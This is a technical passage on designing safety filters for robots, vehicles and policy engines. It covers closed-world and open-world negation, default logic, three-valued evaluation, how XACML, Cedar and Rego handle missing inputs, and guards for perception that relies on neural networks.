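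Local closure is a statement that information about one matter, in one place and time, is complete. Lifschitz gives the general form as "¬p(X) if X is in the domain and not p(X)", and choosing the domain takes thought. One of his programs looks for whole numbers up to *n* that are not the sum of three squares. An earlier rule tries every combination of squares up to *n*. Because this search covers the whole domain, finding no combination that adds up to a number justifies concluding that none exists. A camera that covers half the track doesn't search the whole domain, so detecting nothing doesn't show that the track is clear.

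Local closure comes from research on planning with incomplete information. In the 1990s Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld built a software agent that carried out tasks on Unix computers. The agent had no complete list of the files on the network, but listing a directory gave it a complete list for that directory. They stored the fact that the list was complete as a separate statement, so that the planner could treat an unlisted file as absent from that directory but unknown anywhere else. They also worked out when to withdraw such statements, for instance when a new file might have been added.

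Database researchers developed a similar device, the completeness statement, which is a declaration that a table has every row of a certain kind. A university might declare its enrolment table complete for this term but not for next year, for which registration is still open. The textbook section *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption* (artint.info) gives the example of a query for courses that have no students. The query needs the assumption that the enrolment list is complete, because otherwise a course with no listed students might still have one whom nobody has entered.

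For the railway, the domain includes a distance. If the bus takes 10 seconds to clear the track and trains run at 30 metres per second, "track_in_view" has to mean at least 300 metres of visible track in each direction, plus a margin. It also has to refer to the present, because a view from a minute ago doesn't cover a train that has arrived since.

The conditions also need positive evidence. A rule such as "sensor_working ← not fault_reported" would repeat the original mistake, since a crashed fault monitor reports no faults. Tesla's system for detecting degraded cameras shows the danger, since it often gave no timely alert in the crashes that US regulators reviewed. Better evidence would be something a blind sensor could not produce, such as a current image that shows a fixed marker beside the track. Even that can fail, and at some point the builder has to accept a condition without further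 proof, but the condition is then written down where a reviewer can question it.

Local closure does nothing about a train or a person in full view whom the detector misses. For the corridor robot, with a person at 1 in 200 crossings, 5% of people missed and false alarms at 2% of empty crossings, the chance that somebody is there after an empty report is

(0.005 × 0.05) / (0.005 × 0.05 + 0.995 × 0.98) ≈ 0.00026

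or about 1 in 3,900. If the camera is dead, the empty report carries no information and the chance stays at 1 in 200, nearly 20 times as high. The extra conditions keep the filter from treating the second case as the first. Whether 1 in 3,900 is good enough is a question about the detector and the cost of a collision, and no rule syntax can answer it.

### Why some defaults are unavoidable

A purely open-world filter, which uses strong negation for every hazard, would allow nothing, because some condition would always remain unproved. The robot could cross the corridor only if the filter had positive evidence that it contained no person, no open hatch, no spilled oil, no trailing cable, no loose ceiling panel, and so on without end. Nobody can write down every circumstance that would prevent an action from succeeding, which McCarthy called the qualification problem.

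Reiter made the same point with birds. "All birds fly" is false because of penguins and ostriches, so a careful author writes "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on". But a theorem prover given only the fact that Tweety is a bird can't then conclude that she flies, because it would first have to show that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception.

Reiter's answer was the default, a conclusion that holds in the absence of contrary information. He gave defaults a full theory in 1980, known as default logic. A default has three parts, usually written

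prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A default rule permits its conclusion if the prerequisite holds and the justification is consistent with everything else the system has concluded. For Tweety, the default is "bird : flies / flies".

The same pattern works for the corridor floor. Suppose somebody inspects the floor every morning, and the robot uses the default

inspected : floor_sound / floor_sound

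When the only relevant fact is "inspected", nothing contradicts "floor_sound", so the filter derives it by default. If a maintenance worker then opens a hatch and logs it, another rule derives "¬floor_sound" from the open hatch. The default's justification is no longer consistent with the facts, so the default stops applying and the filter withdraws "floor_sound". If the worker forgets to log the hatch, the default still applies and the robot drives on.

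Defaults translate directly into the rule language. Gelfond and Lifschitz note that programs with both negations are a special case of Reiter's default theories. The floor default becomes "floor_sound ← inspected, not ¬floor_sound". The repaired railway rule is also a default. Its prerequisite is "track in view and sensor working", and "¬train" is both its justification and its conclusion. Most of the effort in writing such a rule goes into choosing the prerequisite, which the careless version, "¬train ← not train", lacks.

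McCarthy proposed circumscription as a different method for the same difficulty. The builder writes one catch-all condition, such as "the robot may cross if nobody is present and nothing is abnormal", and lists known abnormalities separately. Circumscription then considers only those interpretations of the facts in which as few things as possible are abnormal. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) places it with default logic among the best-known attempts to capture common-sense reasoning. Circumscription keeps the rule short and lets engineers add abnormalities later without rewriting it. In a filter, though, an abnormality that nobody has listed or reported still counts as absent.

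If one measurement covers many hazards, they can be removed from the list of assumptions. For example, a sensor that confirms a continuous, unobstructed floor along the robot's path rules out hatches, boxes and fallen panels, as well as some hazards nobody has named. It probably wouldn't detect oil, so some assumptions would remain on the list.

Two defaults can also conflict. Reiter's example is a pair of rules, "if A is not provable, conclude B" and "if B is not provable, conclude A", where the outcome depends on which rule runs first. Two robots that share a corridor could have similar rules, with each allowed to go unless the other goes. The program then has two answer sets, each with a different robot going. If each robot's filter uses the first answer set it finds, both robots may enter. Requiring the permission to appear in every answer set prevents this, but then neither robot can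 go until some other rule resolves the standoff.

Defaults can also favour caution. The rule "train ← not ¬train" assumes a train is present unless the system can prove the track is clear, so even the carelessly written rule "cross ← not train" doesn't permit crossing when there are no facts. But it also treats "unknown" the same as "train", so the filter can't determine whether to back away or edge forward for a better view. Reiter describes another default, for changing worlds, which assumes that a fact stays true after an action unless the system can prove otherwise. This keeps "a vehicle is ahead" in the model after the vehicle disappears into fog, but it also keeps "the corridor is empty" after that observation is out of date.

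### Choosing between closed and open

Closed-world rules have worked well where somebody maintains complete data. Reiter observed that SQL, the standard database query language, uses the closed-world assumption, and businesses have depended on SQL queries for decades.

Closed-world rules spare the builder long lists of negative facts and make queries simpler. A closed-world system can split the question "who has property P or property R?" into two lookups and merge the results. In an open-world system, splitting the question this way can miss answers. If the database contains only "a has P or R", each lookup returns nothing, although *a* is a correct answer to the original question.

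Speed and definite answers both matter in a filter that runs many times a second. Reiter proved that closed-world answers are always definite, whereas an open-world system may answer only that somebody is in one of two cities. But the proof covers what the system concludes from its database, not whether the database is right. When a camera is dead, "unknown" is a better answer than a definite "no person".

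Fewer negative facts can also mean less protection against bad data. Reiter describes a toy scene of blocks on a table, with a rule that if one block supports another, the second does not support the first. A closed-world system can answer queries without this rule, but needs it to detect the error if somebody enters a fact that reverses an existing one. Reiter concludes that a database needs negative knowledge to maintain its integrity, even if it can answer queries without it. Rules such as "the same person cannot be in two rooms" are worth keeping in a filter because a violation suggests a faulty sensor.

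Lifschitz observes in *Two-Valued Logic Programs* that most applications of answer set programming don't use the difference between false and unknown. But many of those applications solve puzzles and scheduling problems, where the author supplies all the input. A robot's filter gets its input from sensors that can fail, so its builders may not be able to ignore the difference. The filter is more like one exception Lifschitz mentions, a planner that works from partial descriptions of the world.

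A filter can use closed rules for some conditions and open-world rules for others. Closed rules suit a condition if somebody has a duty to record every case and the filter can confirm that it reached the record. They work poorly for hazards that can arise unrecorded, as most physical hazards can.

### Systems that mix both assumptions

Lifschitz notes that some programs already treat part of their data as closed and explicitly state what is false in the rest. *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (Raveendran Nair Sheela, Rey and De Grancey, 2026) extends this approach to larger bodies of knowledge. It builds on hybrid MKNF, an existing framework that combines logic programming, with its closed-world "not", and ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts that logicians normally interpret under the open-world assumption. The paper adds strong negation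 to the framework's rules because safety-critical applications often need explicit negative information.

The paper's example is an airport runway. The first version of the rule declares a runway open if the airport has it and no obstacle or closure is known. The paper calls this unsafe because obstacle data may be missing or late. The second version requires positive knowledge that there is no obstacle, but still assumes the runway is not closed unless a closure is known. The paper presents this as a better way to express the requirement, but says little about why closures can keep their default. A plausible reason is that closing a runway is an official decision that somebody has to announce, while debris can appear without anyone reporting it. The rule would still need to check that the notice system is reachable and up to date before applying the default.

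They also consider adding an ordinary condition such as "absence_confirmed" beside "obstacle", which many programmers would try first. But the two can both be true without a logical contradiction. Strong negation rules that out. In Python or C++, `track_clear` and `train_present` would be two unrelated variables, so the builder has to write the check for a conflict by hand.

The paper defines the extended logic, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined, and gives a procedure for computing the conclusions. The runway example illustrates the logic and is not a field trial, so evidence from filters in service would have to come from elsewhere.

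### Going through each "not"

A builder can apply these distinctions to an existing filter without changing its language by reviewing each place where it infers something from missing information. The review has six steps.

1. Find every such place. Besides the word "not", look for empty-list checks, counts compared with zero, "else" branches, missing fields that default to "false", and searches that can time out.
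2. Work out what happens if the information is missing by mistake. "Stop if there is no heartbeat signal" leads to a stop and needs little justification. "Cross if there is no person" leads to a crossing and needs a good one. Default deny also rests on a "not", since it blocks whatever no rule allows, and that one errs towards stopping.
3. Write down what would make silence count as absence: who or what records every case, over which area, and how recently.
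4. If such a source exists, add its conditions to the rule as a local closure. Make sure each condition rests on positive evidence, and review any "not" inside it in the same way.
5. If no such source exists, look for a measurement that establishes the absence directly.
6. If there is neither, either remove the permission or accept the default openly, with a reason and the name of the person who accepted it.

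Suppose the corridor robot's team has extended its original rule to this:

cross ← not person, not closed_off, not hatch_open, not fault

The review might produce the following record.

| Condition | What would justify reading silence as "no" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| not person | The detector ran on a fresh image covering the whole corridor and its side passages | Local closure with those conditions |
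| not closed_off | Staff must register a closure before they put up a barrier, and the robot has just read the register | Local closure, valid only after a successful read |
| not hatch_open | Nothing, since workers don't reliably log hatches | Replace with a floor measurement along the path |
| not fault | Nothing, since a crashed monitor reports no faults | Replace with a self-test that must pass |

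The new rules are longer:

- cross ← ¬person, ¬closed_off, floor_continuous, self_test_passed, not other_hazard
- ¬person ← corridor_in_view, image_fresh, detector_working, not person
- ¬closed_off ← register_read, not closed_off

The condition "not other_hazard" was implicit in the old rule and is now explicit. It covers oil, loose panels and anything else that somebody might report by hand, and no source reports all such hazards. The team could accept the condition because these hazards are rare in this building and the robot is slow, and revisit it if the robot moves to a workshop where oil on the floor is common. If the camera can't see into the side passage, "corridor_in_view" will never hold and the robot will never cross, so the team has to add a sensor there or weaken the condition, for example by letting the robot cross at walking pace.

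## Combining rules when some inputs are missing

The review in the previous section examines each "not" separately. A real filter combines many conditions into one verdict, and a single missing input can change that verdict even when every other input is sound. For example, if the corridor robot can't reach the register of closures, the condition "not closed off" has no value, but the filter still has to decide whether the robot may cross.

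### Default deny

The oldest advice concerns actions that no rule covers. In a 1975 paper on computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule expressly permits it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes their passage on it at length. Engineers now usually call the idea default deny.

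They argued that a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, staff will soon report the robot if it refuses to enter an empty corridor, but nobody will report a blind crossing unless a person was in the way.

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a matching distinction between weak and strong permission. Roughly, an action has weak permission if nothing forbids it and strong permission if something expressly allows it. A default-deny filter requires strong permission, while a filter that blocks only listed hazards requires only weak permission and so allows anything its designers didn't think of.

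This approach requires a rule for every legitimate action. A team that keeps running into refusals may write one very broad permission to end them, which would leave little protection.

Default deny also doesn't settle how to handle missing inputs. A default-deny filter can contain the express permission "cross if no person is detected", and the robot will then cross when the camera is dead. The default applies only to actions that have no rule, so the filter needs a separate way to handle rules whose conditions have no value.

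### Three-valued "and", "or" and "not"

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene worked out how to combine statements when some of them have no value. He was studying computations that might never return an answer, much like the filter's unfinished search for a reason to stop. His tables use three values:

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
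| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

The order of p and q does not matter. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. In each row, the result is true or false only if filling in the unknown value could not change it.

Suppose the robot may cross if there is no person, the floor is continuous and the self-test has passed. If the camera is dead and the floor sensor finds a gap, the whole condition is false, so the filter can refuse without waiting for the camera. If the camera is dead but the floor and the self-test are fine, the condition is unknown. The filter should refuse in both cases but distinguish them, because a new camera image may resolve the unknown result but can't change the false one.

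Programming languages often fail to keep "unknown" separate from true and false. In Python, a missing reading usually has the value `None`, and `not None` is true, so `if not person: cross()` sends the robot across. SQL does use Kleene's tables, but it handles an unknown result differently depending on where the test appears. A WHERE clause drops a row if its test is unknown, while a CHECK constraint, which is supposed to keep bad data out of a table, accepts it. Kleene's tables therefore protect a filter only if its last step allows an action on "true" and blocks it on both "false" and "unknown".

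### Testing every possible world

Kleene's tables can be too cautious because they ignore connections between unknowns. If p is unknown, "p or not p" is unknown too, even though it is true whichever value p has. Suppose one rule lets the robot cross at walking pace when the fire door is open, and another lets it do so when the door is shut. If the door sensor fails, Kleene's tables give "unknown" and the robot waits, although the crossing is acceptable either way.

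A different test uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of the situation. The filter checks every world compatible with its observations and allows the action only if it is acceptable in all of them. This test allows every action for which Kleene's tables give "true", and some for which they give "unknown", such as the crossing with the broken door sensor. It can take much more computing time, because twenty unknown yes-or-no conditions can produce about a million worlds, while the tables need one pass through the formula.

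Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove how much a filter can allow under this test. Their paper is about software agents, but the theorem also applies to a robot. It uses three ingredients:

- R is a set of possible worlds, supplied by the builder, that must include every world that can actually occur.
- obs(w) is what the filter's sensors report in world w.
- A(w) is true if the action is acceptable in world w.

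A filter is sound if it never allows the action in a world of R where the action is unacceptable. The theorem concerns the following filter, which they call g*:

g*(o) = allow if A(w) is true for every w in R with obs(w) = o, and refuse otherwise

The first part of the theorem is that g* is sound and that no sound filter allows more. If g* allows the action after observation o, the action is acceptable in every world that produces o, including the actual one, so g* is sound. If any other sound filter allows the action after o, the action must be acceptable in every world that produces o, which is exactly the condition under which g* allows it.

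According to the second part, a filter can allow all the acceptable cases and no others only if no two worlds look the same and need different decisions. Three worlds are enough to illustrate this:

| World | Camera | Motion sensor in side passage | Crossing acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | No person | No motion | Yes |
| Person in the corridor | Person | No motion | No |
| Person about to leave the side passage | No person | Motion | No |

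With the camera alone, the first and third worlds produce the same input, so g* blocks the crossing in both and the robot never crosses. Better software can't change this, because the same input has to give the same verdict. With the motion sensor added, all three worlds produce different inputs, and g* allows the crossing in the first.

Alglave and Cousot give the example of an agent that helps someone renew a passport. If she edits her form and nothing records the edit, the agent has the same evidence as if she had left the form alone, so it can't mark the right version as ready without another service that reports edits. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of such services is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large collection. But a team with ten candidate services can try all 1,024 combinations.

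Adding a world to the list can only take permissions away, so it is safer to include a doubtful world than to leave it out. But g* also allows the action after any observation that no listed world produces, because "acceptable in every one of them" is trivially true when there are no worlds to check. If nobody listed a world in which the camera returns a black image, g* lets the robot cross when the camera returns one. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to the list of worlds, and the builder needs a separate rule that refuses the action after any observation that no listed world produces.

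Missed detections cause the opposite problem. Suppose the team adds a world in which a person stands in plain view and the camera reports nobody. g* can't distinguish that world from an empty corridor, so it will refuse every crossing. The test doesn't use probabilities, so the team has to decide which worlds are unlikely enough to leave out. Given the corridor robot's figures, a person is present after about 1 in 3,900 empty reports, and leaving out the missed-detection world means accepting that risk.

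A refusal by g* doesn't establish that the action is dangerous, since only one of several possible worlds may be bad. Alglave and Cousot therefore let a filter report a reason for refusing only if the reason holds in every world that matches the observation. With the camera alone, "person in the side passage" would be a guess, so the log should record that the evidence was inconclusive.

For some rules, the filter can check two extreme cases instead of the million worlds. In Alglave and Cousot's rule format, extra facts can add conclusions but never remove them. A conclusion is therefore safe to use if the smallest possible set of facts proves it and the largest possible set doesn't prove its opposite. For the robot, the smallest set contains what the filter has verified, and the largest adds every hazard report that may have been lost. If the verified facts prove "cross" but adding "person"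 would prove "¬cross", the filter withholds permission.

### One request with a missing value

Access-control languages have had to deal with missing inputs for more than twenty years, because the facts about a user or a file often sit on another server. Suppose the robot's team writes its rules in such a language and sends each proposed crossing to a policy engine as a request. There are two rules:

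- Permit crossing if the robot has a delivery scheduled.
- Forbid crossing if a person is in the corridor.

The camera software has crashed, so the request includes the delivery but has no value for "person". The robot should wait, but in XACML, Cedar and Rego, the most obvious way to write these rules can let it cross.

### XACML

OASIS, a standards organisation, publishes XACML, whose current approved version is 3.0. A decision point evaluates the rules and returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy matched) or Indeterminate (it could not evaluate the request). A separate enforcement point then allows or blocks access.

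When a rule looks up a value, the MustBePresent setting determines what happens if the value is missing. If the setting is false, the lookup returns an empty list. A match test on an empty list is false, so a rule that forbids the action doesn't apply. If the setting is true, the lookup returns Indeterminate, and so does the rule.

A combining algorithm then merges the results of the two rules:

| Combining algorithm | Person reported | Value missing, MustBePresent false | Value missing, MustBePresent true |
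|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable, forbidding rule first | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit is less cautious than its name suggests, because it returns Permit if any rule does. Here it returns Permit because a delivery is scheduled, even though a person is in full view. It works well when the permitting rules contain every condition, and badly when some conditions are in separate prohibitions.

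Even an Indeterminate result may not stop the robot. A "deny-biased" enforcement point allows an action only if the result is Permit, but a "permit-biased" one allows it unless the result is Deny. The standard doesn't define how the basic type handles Indeterminate. With these two rules, one wrong choice of lookup setting, combining algorithm or enforcement point is enough to send the robot across.

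The designers had reasons for allowing empty lists. In a 2007 exchange on an OASIS mailing list, Anne Anderson of Sun Microsystems pointed out that an empty list is normal input for some functions, such as one that counts values. A user who belongs to no groups, for example, correctly has an empty list of groups. But the same empty list can result when the server that stores the groups doesn't respond.

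They also refined Indeterminate. A 2008 message on an OASIS list argued that if all the rules in a policy deny access, the policy can't produce a Permit even when its evaluation fails, and that the engine should keep track of this. Version 3.0 does this by labelling each error with the verdicts that could have resulted if evaluation had succeeded. Under deny-overrides, an error in a permitting rule doesn't cancel a valid Permit from another rule, because the outcome would be Permit either way. An error in a forbidding rule does block the Permit, because that rule could have returned Deny. This applies the all-worlds reasoning to whole rules and avoids needless refusals.

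An engine can also report which values were missing, so that the enforcement point can fetch them and resubmit the request. The robot, for example, could restart its camera software before cancelling the crossing.

The standard warns against rules that depend on something not being true. For example, a policy that grants access unless the customer is a credit risk may let the wrong person in if the credit attribute is unavailable. OASIS kept such rules because they can be very efficient, but recommends avoiding them where possible. The standard gives a similar warning about NotApplicable, which many web servers treat as Permit. A web address can have several equivalent spellings, and if a rule protects only one of them, a request with another spelling matches no rule and is allowed.

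In February 2026 OASIS published drafts of a successor. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) contains the core model, and *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines its XML form. The drafts make MustBePresent optional, with false as the default, to simplify policies in most cases. However, a policy writer who forgets to set it will get an empty list instead of an error when an attribute is missing.

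### Cedar

Cedar is a newer language that Amazon developed for application permissions. Its current guide covers version 4.5. According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine denies a request unless a "permit" policy applies, lets one applicable "forbid" policy override every permit, and ignores any policy that raises an error.

The first two rules are as cautious as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but the third can undo them. The team would naturally write the prohibition as `forbid(principal, action, resource) when { context.person };`. If "person" has no value, reading `context.person` raises an error and the engine skips the policy. Only the permit remains, so the robot crosses. An error in a permit policy has the opposite effect, because skipping the policy removes a permission.

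According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the engine ignores the faulty policy, and the developers debated other modes. The comment doesn't include their reasons for choosing this one, but a likely reason is availability. If the engine denied access after any error, one badly written policy could lock out every user. For a shared document service, that may well be worse than ignoring the policy. A refusal is less harmful for a robot that can wait safely.

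Cedar offers several safeguards. Cedar's validator compares policies with a schema, a description of the data each request should contain, and flags references to undefined attributes. This catches misspelled names before anyone deploys the policy. It can't by itself catch an application that leaves out a value the schema promised, which is what happens when the camera software crashes. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud services, suggests testing whether the value exists. For the robot, the prohibition becomes:

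`forbid(principal, action, resource) unless { context has person && context.person == false };`

If "person" is missing, the test after "unless" is false, so the prohibition applies and the robot waits. The blog also suggests having the application override an "allow" whenever the engine reports evaluation errors. This covers errors that nobody anticipated, but errors in unrelated policies can also cause refusals.

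### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a policy engine for cloud software. It descends from Datalog, a relative of Prolog, and its `not` is negation as failure. The team might write:

`allow if { input.scheduled; not input.person }`

In Rego, a reference to a missing field is undefined, and `not` turns undefined into true, so the robot crosses. Most Rego policies also contain the default-deny rule `default allow := false`, but it has no effect here because the permitting rule succeeds.

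Built-in functions that fail also return undefined unless the operator turns on a strict mode, so `not` can turn a function's failure into a permission. This default suits policies that read large documents with many optional fields, because one bad field doesn't halt the evaluation. Rego can also check policies against schemas, but like Cedar's validator, these checks find misspelled fields more readily than fields missing at run time.

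Writing `input.person == false` instead of `not input.person` fixes this. If the value is missing, the comparison is undefined, so the rule fails and the default refuses the request.

In all three languages, the same change works: the permitting rule itself can require "person" to be false. If the value is missing, XACML under deny-unless-permit then returns Deny, and Cedar skips the faulty permit and falls back on its default. This is the strict school bus rule again, with strong negation expressed as a field that must contain "false". The team no longer needs the separate prohibition, which caused the problem when it failed.

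### No gain from less information

In all three languages, the engine failed in the same way. It lost one value and then allowed a crossing that it would have refused with full information. A builder can prevent this by requiring that removing information never turns a refusal into a permission.

Let I and J be sets of inputs, where J contains everything in I and possibly more. If the filter allows an action given I, it must also allow that action given J.

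Michael Tschantz and Shriram Krishnamurthi proposed a property of this kind, which they called "safety", as one standard for judging policy languages in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (2006). Somebody who wants a permission may withhold the information that would block it, and safety removes any advantage from doing so. Jason Crampton and Charles Morisset addressed missing attributes in *PTaCL* (2012), which defines a policy language of that name. If PTaCL's evaluation can't establish whether a policy applies, it keeps the verdicts for both cases, so the final result is a set of possible verdicts. An enforcement point can then allow the action only if "allow" is the only verdict in the set.

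Any filter that uses Kleene's tables and allows an action only on "true" has the property. The proof has two steps:

1. Filling in an unknown never changes a result that was already definite. "P and q" is true only if both parts are true, which leaves nothing to fill in. It is false if one part is false, and it stays false whatever the other turns out to be. The argument for "or" is the same with true and false exchanged, and "not" gives a definite result only for a definite input.
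2. A longer formula combines these operations, so the same holds for the whole formula. If it is true given I, it is also true given J.

For example, the policy "no person, and floor continuous, and self-test passed" allows a crossing only when all three conditions are known to be true, so further inputs can't change that result. If any of the three values is missing, the result is unknown or false, and the robot waits.

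A step that turns "unknown" into "no hazard" breaks the proof. Python's `not None`, the empty list in XACML, the skipped prohibition in Cedar, and Rego's `not` all do this. Turning "unknown" into "hazard" does not break it, because new information can then only lift a refusal. The repaired Cedar rule works this way.

The rules that the robot's team wrote in the previous section don't fully pass. One of them was:

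¬person ← corridor_in_view, image_fresh, detector_working, not person

Suppose the detector reports a person but that message is lost, while the three messages about the camera's state arrive. The rule then derives that nobody is there, and the robot crosses. It would have waited if the message had arrived. The local closure protects against a dead detector but not against a lost detection report.

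The team can fix this by changing the message format so that the detector sends one record containing the time of the image, the area it covers, the result of the self-check and a field that is either "person" or "no person". If the record is lost, all the evidence is missing and the condition is unknown. If the register of closures sends its entries in several pages and the second never arrives, the filter could treat a closed corridor as open, so the reply should also state how many entries to expect.

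The team accepted the condition "not other_hazard" as a default, but it also breaks the property, and changing the format cannot fix this. If a hazard report is lost, the robot could go over spilled oil, so the reporting channel should at least confirm that each report has arrived.

A filter can pass this test and still be unsafe. A filter that allows everything passes because it has no refusals for missing inputs to remove. A filter that relies on an inaccurate detector also passes, because the requirement covers only missing information, not wrong information.

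It also makes the robot depend on more equipment. If a rule requires ten inputs, and each is available 99.9% of the time independently of the others, at least one will be missing at about 1 in 100 crossings. A person is present at only 1 in 200, so the robot would stop about twice as often for missing data as for a person. Requiring fewer inputs reduces these stops, which is another reason to prefer one measurement of the whole floor to a separate report for each hazard.

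## Guarding a system that relies on learned perception

A filter can receive every input it requires and still be wrong, because a neural network can output "no person" while someone stands in full view. That output is recent, complete and explicit, so it passes every check described so far.

Any filter that applies exact rules to learned perception is vulnerable to missed detections. Most detectors give each candidate object a score and discard candidates below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a crouching person who scores 0.45 is discarded, and the rules receive the same input as for an empty floor. A lower threshold would keep this person, along with more shadows and coat stands mistaken for people, but it wouldn't help if the network produced no candidate for the person.

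The guard also misses errors of degree, such as a wrong distance. Under the pedestrian rule in the driving guard described earlier, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² may approach a person 12 metres away at up to 12 m/s. If the network puts that person at 20 metres, the rule allows 15.5 m/s, which is the correct result for the wrong distance.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how such an error can spread. The paper surveys world models, networks that predict how a scene will change if the machine takes a given action. In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is out of sight. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little room to stop. The survey concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish that a system is safe.

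Better training makes these errors rarer. The builder can also make the filter depend less on any single output from the network by adding a sensor that doesn't have to recognise objects, choosing actions based on several possible states, or treating unseen space and unfamiliar inputs as possible hazards.

### A sensor that does not have to name the object

A camera network trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians may have no label for a steel cabinet that has fallen off a lorry, but the cabinet still reflects radar. The driving guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses this fact in its rule about obstacles on the planned path. Its other four rules cover the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed.

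The obstacle rule works in four steps:

1. Join the points of the planned path into a line and mark out a corridor around it.
2. Ignore everything outside the corridor.
3. Search the corridor in two ways, once with the camera's labelled objects and once with radar returns that have no label.
4. Work out the distance the car needs to stop for whatever turns up, and apply the stricter of the two resulting limits.

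For a stationary obstacle, that distance is *v*²/(2*a*) + *vδ*, where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its braking rate and *δ* the delay before the brakes act.

The corridor makes unlabelled radar usable, because radar reflects off parked cars and other objects beside the road, and a car that braked for every return would keep stopping unnecessarily. When the planned path swerves around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. The guard also has logic for a confirmed obstacle that briefly disappears, the kind of loss that US regulators described in the Tesla crashes.

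Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in a driving simulator on 100 matched pairs of short routes, with three random seeds. Both routes in a pair have the same road and the same hazard. One uses familiar objects and layouts, while the other changes their appearance and arrangement. On the unfamiliar routes, the results were:

| Share of routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
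| Completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with the layout (fixed parts of the scene) | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The improvement is substantial, but the counts are small. If each percentage covers all 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9. The unguarded clean-completion figures come from a public leaderboard, whereas the team ran the guarded version itself, so some of the difference could be variation between runs. The test also compares the whole guard with no guard, so it doesn't show how much the radar contributed. One recorded case does illustrate the radar's value. The network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated, and the guard corrected the command.

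On familiar routes, the guard slightly reduced clean completions, from 93.3% to 92.3%. On a second benchmark of familiar scenarios, they fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Such losses would be expected because the guard can only narrow the network's choices. It also can't plan a better route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car there and the run timed out.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that the guard's guarantee holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly. Radar widens the range of hazards that perception can report, but the corridor leaves a gap at the sides. An unlabelled object moving towards the path sets no limit until it enters the path, and the pedestrian rule covers this case only if the network has recognised the object as a pedestrian. The Tempe case was similar, since Uber's software detected the woman but placed her outside the car's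 path.

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. The corridor robot's main detector misses 5% of people and its second sensor misses 10%. Suppose the robot stops if either one reports somebody. If their misses are independent, the chance that a person is present after two empty reports is

(0.005 × 0.05 × 0.10) / (0.005 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 0.000026

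or about 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 3,900 for the main detector alone. If the second sensor misses everyone the main detector misses, the chance is about 1 in 3,800, so it adds nothing. In both cases false alarms rise from 2% to about 4% of empty crossings. Two cameras that feed the same network will probably be closer to the bad case than a camera and a radar, because darkness or an unusual posture affects both cameras alike.

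### Acting on a set of possible states

A classifier normally returns its best answer and discards the rest. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead, with a stated chance that the true answer is among them. It works with any classifier and needs only some labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. With 99 such images and a target of 95%, the procedure is:

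1. For each image, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those that don't exceed the cut-off.

The score of the new image's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the cut-off at least 95% of the time. This argument requires the new image and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they were equally likely to come in any order.

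In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used the method in a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions from a machine's options. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A network assigns each image to one of 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings, and the aircraft can go straight, left or right. They first computed which actions would be acceptable in each state if perception were perfect. At run time, the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the prediction set. This resembles the test of all compatible worlds, except that a network produces a new list of worlds for each image.

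Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, so that every state with a probability of at least 10% enters the set. If the network gives 70% to "centred", 25% to "slightly left" and 5% to "far left", the set contains the first two states. If all three actions are acceptable when the aircraft is centred, but only "straight" and "right" when it is slightly left, the shield allows "straight" and "right". A blurred image might put both "far left" and "far right" in the set. No action is acceptable in both states, so the shield would allow none.

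The team tested the shield on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, and calculated the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. A run failed if the robot left the taxiway or turned too far. The shield generally failed less often than one that relied on the network's best answer, and at 95% confidence it also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew larger, so the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs.

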